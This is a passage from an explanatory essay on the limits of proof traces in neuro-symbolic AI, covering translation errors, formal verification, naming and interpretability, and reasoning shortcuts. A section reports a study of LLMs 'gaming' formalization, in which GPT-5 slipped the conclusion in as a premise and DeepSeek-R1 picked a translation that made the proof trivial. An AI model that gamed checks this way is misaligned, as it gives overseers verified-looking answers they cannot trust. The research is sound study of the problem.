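Even when the translation is right and the proof is valid, the trace doesn't show how its premises were chosen. With a large rule base, something has to select the rules the solver receives, often a search program that ranks them by similarity to the question. If Dana hangs up on a fraudster and the search fails to return the rule allowing this, the solver will prove `BAD(h1)` from the hang-up rule, and the proof won't record that another rule existed. Developers can log the candidate rules and their scores, which would reveal the omission but not why the missing rule scored low.

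The trace also contains only one proof when there may be many. A prover that works backwards usually stops at the first proof it finds. In the alarm program, it may use the burglary to prove that Mary calls when it could equally have used an earthquake. A reader could easily conclude that Mary called because of the burglary and would not have called without it. Developers can ask for all the proofs, but the number grows quickly. A conclusion with ten conditions, each provable in two ways, has 1,024 proofs.

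Some conclusions rest on a fact's absence. A rule base might allow for fraudsters by adding a condition to the hang-up rule:

`hang-up(H) ∧ ARG2(H,S) ∧ someone(S) ∧ not fraudster(S) → BAD(H)`

In Prolog and many similar languages, `not fraudster(S)` means that the solver tried to prove `fraudster(S)` and failed. This differs from the ¬ of ordinary logic, which needs positive grounds. The failure could mean that the caller was honest, that nobody had recorded the fraud, or that the translator had written `scammer` instead, and the trace looks the same in all three cases. A later fact can also overturn the conclusion, which never happens to a proof in ordinary first-order logic. The argument that a false conclusion implies a false premise still works, but only if "everything relevant is on record" counts as a premise, and that premise doesn't appear in the trace.

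A proof trace also leaves out the reasons behind its rules. The best-known example is MYCIN, a medical expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s. It used several hundred if-then rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Its proof trace was accurate, and people could query it. When MYCIN asked a doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply and the goal that rule served. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion.

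William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that its explanations weren't enough. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), Clancey discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to growing bone and teeth and discolours the teeth. MYCIN didn't need this reason to apply the rule, so its developers left it out, and a user could not retrieve it by repeatedly asking WHY. But a doctor needs the reason to judge whether to make an exception, for example when a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug is available.

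Another of Clancey's examples is harder to spot. One rule about meningitis applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition was included, and placed first, so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but it reads like a medical claim about adults. The rule expressed common sense about conducting an interview in the same form as medical knowledge, and the trace displayed both alike.

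Developers can write the reasons down as further rules, from which the system derives the original one. This helps, but those rules have reasons too, and at some point the developers have to stop. Dana's case shows why the stopping point matters. Hanging up is rude because it cuts off a person who may have more to say. Anyone who saw that reason could tell without a debugger that hanging up on an answering machine isn't rude.

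### Answers without a proof

Some systems also give answers that have no trace. Some of Logic-LM's formulas still don't run after repeated attempts at translation. The published code can then either guess at random or use the answer that the language model reached by reasoning in prose. The first premise fails for both kinds of answer because neither comes from a logical form.

How often a system needs a fallback depends on the translator. In the basic version of Ramírez and Alvarez's system, the solver could run only 60.8% of Qwen's translations, so a fallback would have needed to answer 47 of the 120 puzzles. With repairs, that number fell to two. Overall accuracy scores mix proved and unproved answers, as do user interfaces that present them alike. A system can label each answer as proved or not, or decline to answer when it has no proof. Without the label, somebody who audits the rule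 base may approve every rule and still know nothing about a third of the answers.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Software verification shows how much a checked proof can establish when its premises and conclusion are both precise. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. Such tests can find a crash but can't rule one out, because they always leave some inputs untried, whereas a proof covers every input within its bounds.

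Nobody has to read every line of the proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), because the proof checker checks them. People still have to read the statement that each proof establishes and the assumptions behind it.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the small test programs through which OSS-Fuzz passes data to a library. Each proof shows that, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment, the compiled program will exit normally on the specified inputs under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

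Within those bounds, the proofs settle the question as long as the model matches the real machine. They don't establish that a library's output is correct, so a program that decodes every image upside down could satisfy them all. They also don't cover functions that the test programs never call. They apply only to the RISC-V version, not to the same source code compiled for an ordinary laptop's processor.

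## Whether the logical form says what the sentence said

The argument's second premise is that the translator preserves the meaning of each sentence. The solver's guarantee depends on this premise, which is why *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) calls the guarantee "powerful but conditional".

Suppose that a company handbook contains the sentence "Employees who work nights get a bonus." A faithful translation is:

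`∀x (Employee(x) ∧ Nights(x) → Bonus(x))`

Somebody asks whether Ana gets a bonus. The company's records show that Ana is an employee and a guard, but not which hours Ana works, so the right answer is "uncertain". The table shows five translation errors and the solver's answer after each.

| Error | What the translator writes | What it means | Does Ana get a bonus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed implication | `∀x (Bonus(x) → Employee(x) ∧ Nights(x))` | Only employees who work nights get a bonus | uncertain |
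| Wrong quantifier | `∃x (Employee(x) ∧ Nights(x) → Bonus(x))` | Something gets a bonus if it is an employee who works nights | uncertain |
| Dropped condition | `∀x (Employee(x) → Bonus(x))` | Every employee gets a bonus | true |
| Invented premise | the correct rule and `∀x (Guard(x) → Nights(x))` | Guards work nights | true |
| Conclusion as premise | the correct rule and `Bonus(Ana)` | Ana gets a bonus | true |

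The formula with the wrong quantifier has almost no content. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its condition is false, so a single desk makes this one true, because a desk isn't an employee.

The first two errors leave the answer about Ana unchanged, so checking that answer would not reveal them. Brunello and colleagues count this among the known weaknesses of judging translations by the answers they lead to. If the records show that Ben, an employee, received a bonus for good sales, the reversed rule will later lead the solver to conclude, without justification, that he works nights.

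*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists these errors and others, such as dropping a "not", swapping a predicate's arguments, leaving out a premise, and adding premises that contradict each other. Part of the list comes from research on human students, including a study of 604,000 faulty translations.

Such errors are easy to overlook. Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), in *NL2LOGIC*, present a translator whose formulas are grammatical 99% of the time. They illustrate it with a sentence about Rina, who is either a student unaware that caffeine is a drug or a non-student who is aware of it. The formula in their illustration is:

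`(Student(Rina) ∧ Aware(Rina)) ∨ (¬Student(Rina) ∧ ¬Aware(Rina))`

This makes Rina either an aware student or an unaware non-student, which is wrong on both sides of the "or".

A solver will reject a formula with a missing bracket, and it can detect premises that contradict each other. The faulty translations in the table have neither problem, and each would be correct for some other handbook. For example, `∀x (Employee(x) → Bonus(x))` correctly translates "Employees get a bonus." The translations are wrong only because they don't match the English sentences in this handbook, which the solver never receives and couldn't interpret.

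### Bending the translation to get a proof

When a language model writes both the premises and the proof, it could choose premises that make the proof work. Kim and colleagues tested for this by giving GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 a set of 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from another benchmark, Multi-LogiEval. The models wrote in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. Kim and colleagues call it gaming when an unfaithful translation allows a proof that a faithful one would not, whatever the reason for the mistranslation.

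In the first arrangement, the model wrote the formulas and the proof in one pass. In some runs it was free to choose its answer. In others it had to prove the conclusion true and, separately, prove it false, or report failure. A third version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Consistent premises can't support both a statement and its negation, so if both proofs succeeded, either at least one translation was wrong or the problem itself was faulty.

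Lean accepted 87 to 99% of what the models wrote, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. Models that had to prove the wrong answer usually reported failure. On FOLIO, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems, depending on the model and the instructions. But eight FOLIO problems were faulty, and some of them state both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. Without the faulty problems, at most four cases remained in any condition. The hint may have had a small effect. Among the wrong answers that Kim and colleagues classified, the translation was unfaithful in 17 of 49 with the hint and in 12 of 75 without it.

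The second arrangement separated the two tasks. The model first wrote the formulas and left the proof blank. It then received its formulas back with the English text and instructions to fill in the proof and change nothing else. The two models now went wrong in different ways.

GPT-5 added premises during the proof step in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to sort 105 of these cases. In 59, the new premise was the conclusion itself. In 17 it was everyday knowledge that the text hadn't stated, in 13 it had no basis, and in 12 it made the premises contradictory. Most of the affected problems had an added premise in only one or two of their three runs, and the runs with added premises took more attempts on average. This suggests that GPT-5 added premises as a fallback after proofs failed.

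DeepSeek-R1 changed its premises in only two runs. When its answers were wrong, the fault was in the formulas from the first step.

A simple program can detect GPT-5's additions by comparing the premises before and after the proof step, without interpreting any English. This comparison misses DeepSeek-R1's errors because the same wrong premises appear in both versions. Finding those errors requires comparing the formulas with the text.

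FOLIO's Case 177 shows the difference. According to the text, the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo and the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The question is whether the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. GPT-5's translation treated the medals as won in a place, but the conclusion as about an event:

- premise: `WonMostMedalsInLocation(US, Tokyo)`
- conclusion: `WonMostMedalsInEvent(US, LastOlympics)`

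The two predicates differ, so the proof needs a bridging rule. For any country c, event e and location l:

`HeldIn(e,l) ∧ WonMostMedalsInLocation(c,l) → WonMostMedalsInEvent(c,e)`

The text doesn't contain this rule, and GPT-5 didn't supply it. Instead, it added the conclusion as a premise in the proof step. Its final answer was still "uncertain", and it identified the added premise as illegitimate.

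DeepSeek-R1 translated both the premise and the conclusion as `wonMostMedals(US, lastOlympic)`. It had noted in its written reasoning that this translation "would make the theorem trivial". The proof then took one step, and DeepSeek-R1 answered "true".

The benchmark's answer is also "true". A test that scored only answers would therefore mark DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong, although GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully.

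Kim and colleagues' reassuring result covers only errors that their methods could detect. Claude Opus 4.5, which they used to judge faithfulness, missed DeepSeek-R1's error in Case 177. In another problem, it missed that "a design by Max" had become a design that Max adores. People who checked 50 of the cases found six in which Claude had missed an error. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model by rewarding it for every proof that Lean accepts.

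### Errors in the answer key

Kim and colleagues classified 124 wrong answers from the one-pass runs and judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so either the judge or the benchmark was wrong in these cases.

The reference formulas that researchers use to score translators are often wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers trained in logic check the formulas in two benchmarks. The reviewers found errors in 117 of 275 formulas (42.5%) from FOLIO, which experts had written, and in 42 of 100 sampled from MALLS, which GPT-4 had generated. Most of the incorrect formulas were grammatical but had the wrong meaning.

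FOLIO used a prover to filter out problems whose formulas gave the wrong answer. Such a filter can't catch a wrong formula that leads to the right answer, as the reversed bonus rule does for Ana.

After the reviewers corrected the references, the measured accuracy of three language models on FOLIO rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, gained the most, rising from 50.9% to 74.2%. The faulty references had caused correct translations to be marked wrong.

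Language models can reduce the work of making such corrections. When a model flagged doubtful formulas and proposed replacements, the dataset could reach 90% accuracy with people reviewing fewer than 20% of the entries. Without that help, they would have had to review more than 76%.

### Sentences with no single correct form

The reviewers also marked 49 of the 275 FOLIO entries and 51 of the 100 MALLS entries as ambiguous, meaning that even with a fixed set of predicates, people could defend two or more formulas with different meanings. They initially disagreed about ambiguity in 10% of the FOLIO entries and 13% of the MALLS entries.

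"Employees who work nights and weekends get a bonus" is a sentence of this kind. It could mean that an employee has to do both, or that either is enough:

- `∀x (Employee(x) ∧ Nights(x) ∧ Weekends(x) → Bonus(x))`
- `∀x (Employee(x) ∧ (Nights(x) ∨ Weekends(x)) → Bonus(x))`

The translator has to pick one reading of an ambiguous sentence, and the resulting formula doesn't show that there was another. A model may not pick consistently. Kim and colleagues found that a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. But if a company's managers see both versions of an ambiguous bonus rule, they can settle a question that their handbook left open.

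Other differences come from the choice of predicates. Besides the formula for "Every student passed some exam" that relates students to exams, Brunello and colleagues give two other correct translations. One introduces grades. The other is shorter:

`∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))`

This logical form is true in the same situations as the English sentence, but it doesn't represent exams as separate things, so a solver can't use it to work out who passed which exam. The best translation depends on the questions people will ask.

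Ordinary texts also leave out background that their readers already have. Unless the translator adds it, the solver can't prove some conclusions that any reader would draw, as in Case 177. But a translator that adds whatever seems obvious is inventing premises, which can be false. The bridging rule in Case 177 implies that a country with the most medals "in Tokyo" had the most at every Olympics held there, but Tokyo also hosted the 1964 Games, where the Soviet Union won more medals than the United States.

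This is a practical problem in law. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested five language models on real contracts and found that the models introduced assumptions the contracts didn't state, while solvers were more conservative. Developers could keep background premises in a separate, labelled list, so that people can accept or reject each one. The premises might still be false, but readers wouldn't mistake them for part of the contract.

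### How much better translators have become

Mathematical statements avoid many of these difficulties, because their terms have exact definitions. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning Lean found it well formed, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

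Their own system was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could look up definitions, request drafts and read Lean's error messages. Of its 227 translations, 198 compiled (87.2%), but only 131 were accepted (57.7%). Three reviewers examined all 67 that compiled but were rejected, and a majority confirmed that 54 were wrong. An expert checked 70 of the accepted translations and found 67 faithful. These audits imply that about 30% of the translations that compiled were wrong.

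One of the statements was that a nonempty set of real square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's translation looks almost identical, but Lean's mathematical library gives every matrix an inverse, which it defines as zero if the matrix isn't invertible. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions without containing the identity. By leaving out the assumption that the matrices are invertible, the agent turned a true statement into a false one. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

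Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of Lean's error messages. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected nine of these. With the error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76, so accepted translations rose from 45 to 127. But the messages only help a model make a formula compile, and a model can do that by changing the formula's meaning. Logic-LM and other systems that return a solver's error messages to the translator run the same risk.

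Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did much better. With no tools and one attempt per statement, each produced translations that GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted for 83% of the statements. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.2 had accepted 21% of its own translations. It rejected 54 of the later models' translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and attributed only four to translation errors, most of the others to mistakes by GPT-5.2, and some to defects in the textbook statements. GPT-5.2 also gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that were proved equivalent in Lean.

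These figures don't give the later models' error rate. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Claude Opus 5.5 was also reviewing its own work. In a trial on cases that people had already labelled, the same review procedure missed about one in six errors.

The results nevertheless weaken the objection that language models can't translate faithfully, at least for statements with precise terms and an established library of definitions. They also change what an automatic judge is good for. Suppose that a fraction e of a translator's formulas are wrong, and that the judge rejects a fraction f of the correct ones and accepts a fraction m of the wrong ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is then:

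`e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)`

Suppose the judge rejects 10% of correct formulas and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the formulas are wrong, 79% of those it rejects are actually wrong. If only 1% are wrong, that falls to 8%. As translators improve, people who check the rejected formulas will mostly find correct ones, and they may stop looking carefully before they reach a wrong one. Someone who relies on a particular formula also can't infer from a low average error rate that it is right.

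### Translating there and back

Several methods try to check individual translations without a reference formula. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a round trip:

1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. In a fresh session, the model translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule.
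3. In another fresh session, it translates this new English into a second formula.
4. A solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent.

If the two formulas aren't equivalent, a language model examines the rule, the new English and both formulas, and decides which step first changed the meaning. The system repairs that step and tries again, up to three times.

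Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two formulas were equivalent for 45 to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. Repair raised that share to between 79 and 86%. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's translations, the share reached 91% for traffic law and 95% for wildlife law.

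The equivalence check misses an error in the first step unless a later step also changes the meaning. Suppose the first step drops the night-shift condition from the bonus rule and produces `∀x (Employee(x) → Bonus(x))`. The second step correctly renders this as "Every employee gets a bonus", and the third correctly turns that sentence back into the same formula. The solver finds the two formulas equivalent because it compares them only with each other, not with the original sentence. The check could catch the error if, for example, the model "corrected" the implausible formula in a later step. More accurate models would make such changes less often, so the check would catch fewer of their first-step errors.

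Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an omission can survive the round trip, and they had a separate, smaller model compare the original rule with the English from the second step. It classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that had passed the equivalence check. Rules that had failed were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to be classified this way. But the smaller model is unreliable on legal text. One of the researchers also read 25 formulas without knowing the solver's results, and judged 13 of the 14 that had passed to be faithful, along with 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had minor faults. The sample is too small to establish a difference between the two groups, and most of the failures in it were false alarms.

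### Comparing several translations

In another method, two or more translators work independently from the original sentence, and a solver checks whether their formulas are equivalent. If one formula omits the night-shift condition and the other includes it, the solver can produce a case where they differ, such as an employee who works days and gets no bonus.

Disagreement between translations can also mean that the sentence is ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats formulas that aren't equivalent as a sign that a requirement needs clarification. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) instead uses the differences between several candidates to guide the translators towards a common formula. If the sentence had two meanings, agreeing on one formula hides the other meaning.

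A system that accepts only unanimous translations has higher soundness, meaning that more of the formulas it accepts are right, but lower coverage, the share of sentences for which it gives any result. Suppose two translators each get 90 out of 100 sentences right. If they never fail on the same sentence, they agree on 80, all of them correct, and people have to look at the other 20. If they make the same ten mistakes, they agree on all 100, and comparing them reveals none of the mistakes.

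Real language models fall between these extremes, since they learn from similar texts and tend to share errors. Zhang and colleagues saw this in their two judges. Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the second opinion seldom changed the result. Comparison is therefore least useful for natural mistakes, such as an assumption about guards' working hours that every model would make.

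### Rules that people approve in advance

Companies apply the same rules many times, so it is practical to have people check the translations once, before anyone uses them. Amazon Web Services sells a system of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it.

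The system turns the company's documents into logical rules and a list of variables, each with a name, a type and a description. Because many users can't read logic, it shows them the rules in ordinary language. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, users then use generated scenarios to test whether the rules are right, and sample questions with answers to test whether the system translates them correctly. The company saves a fixed version of the tested rules and deploys it. When the chatbot produces an answer, several language models translate it into logic for checking.

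People can catch errors here that the equivalence check in a round trip can't, because they know what the policy is supposed to mean. Somebody who reads "Every employee gets a bonus" will notice that it doesn't mention the night shift. But they are reading another translation, and if its wording is smoother than the formula behind it, they may approve a rule they haven't seen.

Tests avoid that problem by checking what the formula implies. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) automates such tests for mathematics. A language model derives statements that should or shouldn't follow from the original sentence, and a prover checks whether each one follows from the formula. On the paper's benchmark, this method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful translations, compared with 63.3% for a language-model judge, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. The method misses any error that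 doesn't change the result of at least one test. For example, a test about Ana would miss the error in the reversed bonus rule, but a test about Ben would catch it.

Advance approval also covers only the rules, not the translations of new questions and answers, which the models produce on the spot. If the models turn "Ana stayed late on Tuesday" into `Nights(Ana)`, the solver will correctly apply a correctly translated rule and confirm a bonus that Ana hasn't earned.

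## What the predicate names stand for

The solver that confirmed Ana's bonus didn't use the meaning of `Nights`, and would have given the same answer if the translator had written `Lefthanded` throughout. People who audit the bonus rule read `Nights` as an English word, and the argument's third premise is that they can rely on that reading. Whether the reading is reliable depends on what determines which employees the predicate applies to, and the formula doesn't contain that information.

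### McDermott's renaming test

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed a test for AI programs that contain impressive names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Some programs of the time stored the idea that happiness is a state of mind as a link from an item named `HAPPINESS` to another named `STATE-OF-MIND`. McDermott suggested that the programmer rename `STATE-OF-MIND` as `G1073` and "see if he still admires his system". Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the test in his essay *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) and adds that if all the names were arbitrary, nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes another of McDermott's examples, a program whose main loop is named `UNDERSTAND`.

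Under this test, the hang-up rule becomes:

`G1(H) ∧ G2(H,S) ∧ G3(S) → G4(H)`

The formula still has some content. It has three conditions and a conclusion, `G4` applies to the same thing as `G1`, and `G2` connects that thing to another. But it no longer has anything to do with telephones or manners. With different names, it could be a rule about medicine:

`tetracycline-dose(H) ∧ given-to(H,S) ∧ under-eight(S) → UNSAFE(H)`

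If the facts change in the same way, the solver proves `G4(h1)` in the same nine lines that proved `BAD(h1)`. This is true of exact logic in general. Let r be a renaming that never gives two predicates the same new name. Then for any premises Γ and any conclusion φ,

`Γ ⊢ φ` if and only if `r(Γ) ⊢ r(φ)`

where ⊢ means that the formula on the right is provable from those on the left. Exact unification checks only whether two predicate names are the same, and the renaming preserves that. The exceptions are symbols that the solver itself defines, such as = and +. (Renaming can also change the answers of a prover that matches symbols by similarity, because a new name has a different embedding.)

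So in exact logic, people use the meanings of the names, but the machine doesn't. This can be enough if people supply the facts. When MYCIN prompted a doctor for a patient's age, the doctor understood the question and looked at the right patient, so the symbol had its intended meaning. In the alarm program, no person interprets the camera images. A network receives an image and returns a number, and the word `burglary` plays no part in the calculation.

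### Whether logic is more interpretable than a neural network

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, built a general argument on the renaming test in the 2022 post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Wentworth's example is a small causal model in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery.

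1. The model's behaviour doesn't depend on its labels. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.
2. To interpret a model is to find out what its internal parts correspond to in the world.
3. Anyone who wants to interpret a logical or probabilistic model therefore has to ignore the labels and work out what each variable actually represents.
4. That is the same task as working out what a neuron represents, and people are no better at it for one kind of system than for the other.

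Wentworth adds that neural networks at least look as opaque as they are, whereas somebody who sees a variable named "sprinkler" will think they know what it means.

The point about labels is correct, but the definition of interpretation is too narrow, because some useful things are still possible without meaningful names. A proof in arbitrary tokens still shows which rules and facts the solver used, and a person can still delete the rule that produced `G4(h1)`. But an auditor could no longer compare the rules with a law or code of conduct, and a debugger could no longer ask Dana whether the answering machine counts as `someone`.

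In the comments, Wentworth found this objection at least partly convincing. If researchers discovered that a neural network was performing standard probabilistic inference over a large set of variables, that would be great progress even if they didn't know what any of the variables meant. People who build a system to work this way know from the start what kind of inference it performs. But Wentworth still thought that the vast majority of the work of interpreting a system lies in connecting its internals to the world.

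A label also makes testing easier than Wentworth allows. If a network's output is named `burglary`, people can show the network photographs of burglars and of neighbours coming home late, and count its mistakes. With an unlabelled neuron, they would first have to guess what to test for. But it is equally hard to show that either is reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and some labels are poor guides, as the medical concept names were in Basu and colleagues' experiment.

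In a review of Wentworth's post, Steven Byrnes agreed with its main point but thought the title went too far. He suggested "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too" instead. He imagined solving the same problem with deep learning and with a probabilistic program. If deep learning takes 5,000 unlabelled parameters and the program takes 5, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If they take a quadrillion and a trillion, the program may still be easier in some sense, but nobody will understand either.

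Other commenters thought the important difference was between building a model and learning one. Somebody could choose the meaning of every neuron in advance and set the weights by hand. The resulting neural network would be perfectly interpretable, but it wouldn't be deep learning. On this view, logical models have a reputation for being interpretable because people wrote them. If a program inferred a billion-variable model from data, the variables would have no labels, because nobody would have had time to write them.

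A commenter who works on probabilistic programming was more hopeful about learned models, because researchers usually restrict the search for symbolic models to structures that people can understand. People also already build enormous symbolic models that no individual fully grasps, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software. Byrnes accepted that this works for a model of handwritten characters, but doubted that it would work for a model of the whole world, perhaps a billion times more complicated, because somebody would have to find English names for the intuitions that a great physicist uses when thinking about mathematics. The two still disagreed about whether learned symbolic models can stay readable as they grow, and small examples can't settle that.

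Under the post that compares cars with elephants, Wentworth also debated Krueger about systems in which a network produces symbols and a solver reasons with them. Wentworth likes such systems in principle. But training a network to produce the right symbols for given inputs doesn't ensure that the symbols have their intended meaning, so Wentworth thinks researchers must first interpret the network and connect each symbol to the right internal structure. Dividing the system into modules helps little if nobody knows the meaning of what passes between them.

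Krueger replied that this depends on what "interpret" means. If it means reverse-engineering networks as researchers do now, Krueger thinks it isn't necessary. If it means having justified confidence that the symbols are correct, it isn't necessary either, because they could be correct without anyone knowing it. If it just means that the symbols are correct, the claim is a tautology. Krueger thinks confidence could also come from experiments, or from a theory of which training methods give symbols their intended meaning. Neither of them thinks training on correct answers is enough by itself, but they disagree about whether the remedy has to involve looking inside the network.

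### Neural predicates

Research on neuro-symbolic systems has since produced part of the theory that Krueger had in mind. Much of it concerns neural predicates, which a network evaluates, as with `burglary` in the alarm program. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced them with a program that adds handwritten digits. Its only rule is:

`digit(X,A) ∧ digit(Y,B) ∧ Z = A + B → addition(X,Y,Z)`

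`X` and `Y` are images, and a network gives the probability that each image shows a 0, a 1, and so on up to 9. The training examples are pairs of images labelled with their sum. For a pair labelled 9, the program calculates the probability of a correct answer by adding up the ten ways to get there:

`P(9) = P(X is 0)·P(Y is 9) + P(X is 1)·P(Y is 8) + … + P(X is 9)·P(Y is 0)`

It then works out how much each of the network's outputs affected this total, and training adjusts the network to increase it. As Manhaeve and colleagues put it, the logic and the network each treat the other as a black box. The network never receives a label for an individual digit, which saves people the work of labelling every concept the rules mention. Afterwards, the same network can read the digits of longer numbers without further training.

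That last step works only if the network has learned to recognise digits, and the sums don't always ensure this. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set with only two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A network could take the 4 for a 3, the 5 for a 6, the 3 for a 1 and the 2 for a 4, and still get both sums right. There are ten ways to read the first pair and six ways to read the second, so 60 readings fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, eliminates all 59, because the first means the 5 can only be a 5, and the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

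### Two readings that fit every example

In other tasks, no amount of data is enough. The simplest case is exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Many staircase lights with a switch at each end work this way. The light is on when one switch is up and the other is down, and off otherwise.

Suppose that a network looks at a photograph of one switch at a time and gives the probability that it is up. The solver knows the rule for the light. The training data consist of pairs of photographs, labelled only with whether the light was on. If the network is consistent, it can read the switches in four ways:

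| How the network reads a switch | Both down | Only first up | Only second up | Both up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | off | on | on | off |
| Inverted (up as down, down as up) | off | on | on | off |
| Always up | off | off | off | off |
| Always down | off | off | off | off |
| *The actual light* | *off* | *on* | *on* | *off* |

Two of the four readings fit every example, and one of these is wrong about every switch. More photographs wouldn't help, because the table already covers every combination. Nor would a better training method, as long as it uses only the labels. If p and q are the probabilities that the network assigns to each switch being up, the solver calculates:

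`P(light on) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q`

Replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q gives the same value, so the two readings fit the labels equally well throughout training, even when p and q are not close to 0 or 1.

Now somebody adds a rule for a fan that runs whenever the first switch is up:

`up(switch1) → fan-on`

The rule is correct and the solver applies it correctly, but with the inverted network the answer is wrong every time. An auditor who had approved both rules and seen a perfect record on the light would have had no warning. Training labels that gave the number of switches that were up would have prevented the problem, because the inverted network would have answered two when both switches were down.

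Researchers call the inverted reading a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines one as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that shortcuts can occur in systems besides DeepProbLog, whenever the rules allow a correct answer to follow from wrong concepts and the training objective doesn't measure the quality of the concepts. People often expect concepts to be understandable because they comply with the rules, as Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) note in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, but the inverted switches also comply perfectly with the rule for the light.

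### Pedestrians and red lights

In the best-known example with practical consequences, a network takes images from a car's dashboard camera and outputs whether they show a green light, a red light or a pedestrian. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Since either is enough, the network can mislabel every pedestrian as a red light and the car will still stop in the right places.

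The confusion does no harm in a car that only ever uses this rule, and Marconato and colleagues stress that shortcuts don't reduce accuracy on the original task. But if somebody asks why the car stopped, the proof trace may show a red light on a street that has no traffic lights. If a company reuses the network in an ambulance whose rule allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Formal verification doesn't prevent this, because a proof that the car always stops for pedestrians shows only that it stops whenever the network applies the predicate `pedestrian`, which may not be when pedestrians are present.

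The number of possible shortcuts grows very quickly. If the network processes the whole scene at once, it can assign any combination of concepts to any scene. For the two switches, there are 256 possible assignments. Sixteen of them always give the right answer about the light, and 15 of those 16 are shortcuts. A label that follows from M different combinations multiplies the number of successful assignments by M to the power M. The driving task has three concepts and so eight combinations. Only one of these, a green light with no red light and no pedestrian, means "go", and the other seven mean "stop". There are therefore 7⁷, or 823,543, assignments that always give the right answer, and all but one of them are wrong about the concepts in at least one scene.

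Such counts don't show how often a real network learns a shortcut, since training may make some assignments more likely than others. Marconato and colleagues list many benchmark studies in which networks learned shortcuts under ordinary training, but they say it is hard to tell how often this happens in real applications.

### Finding and preventing shortcuts

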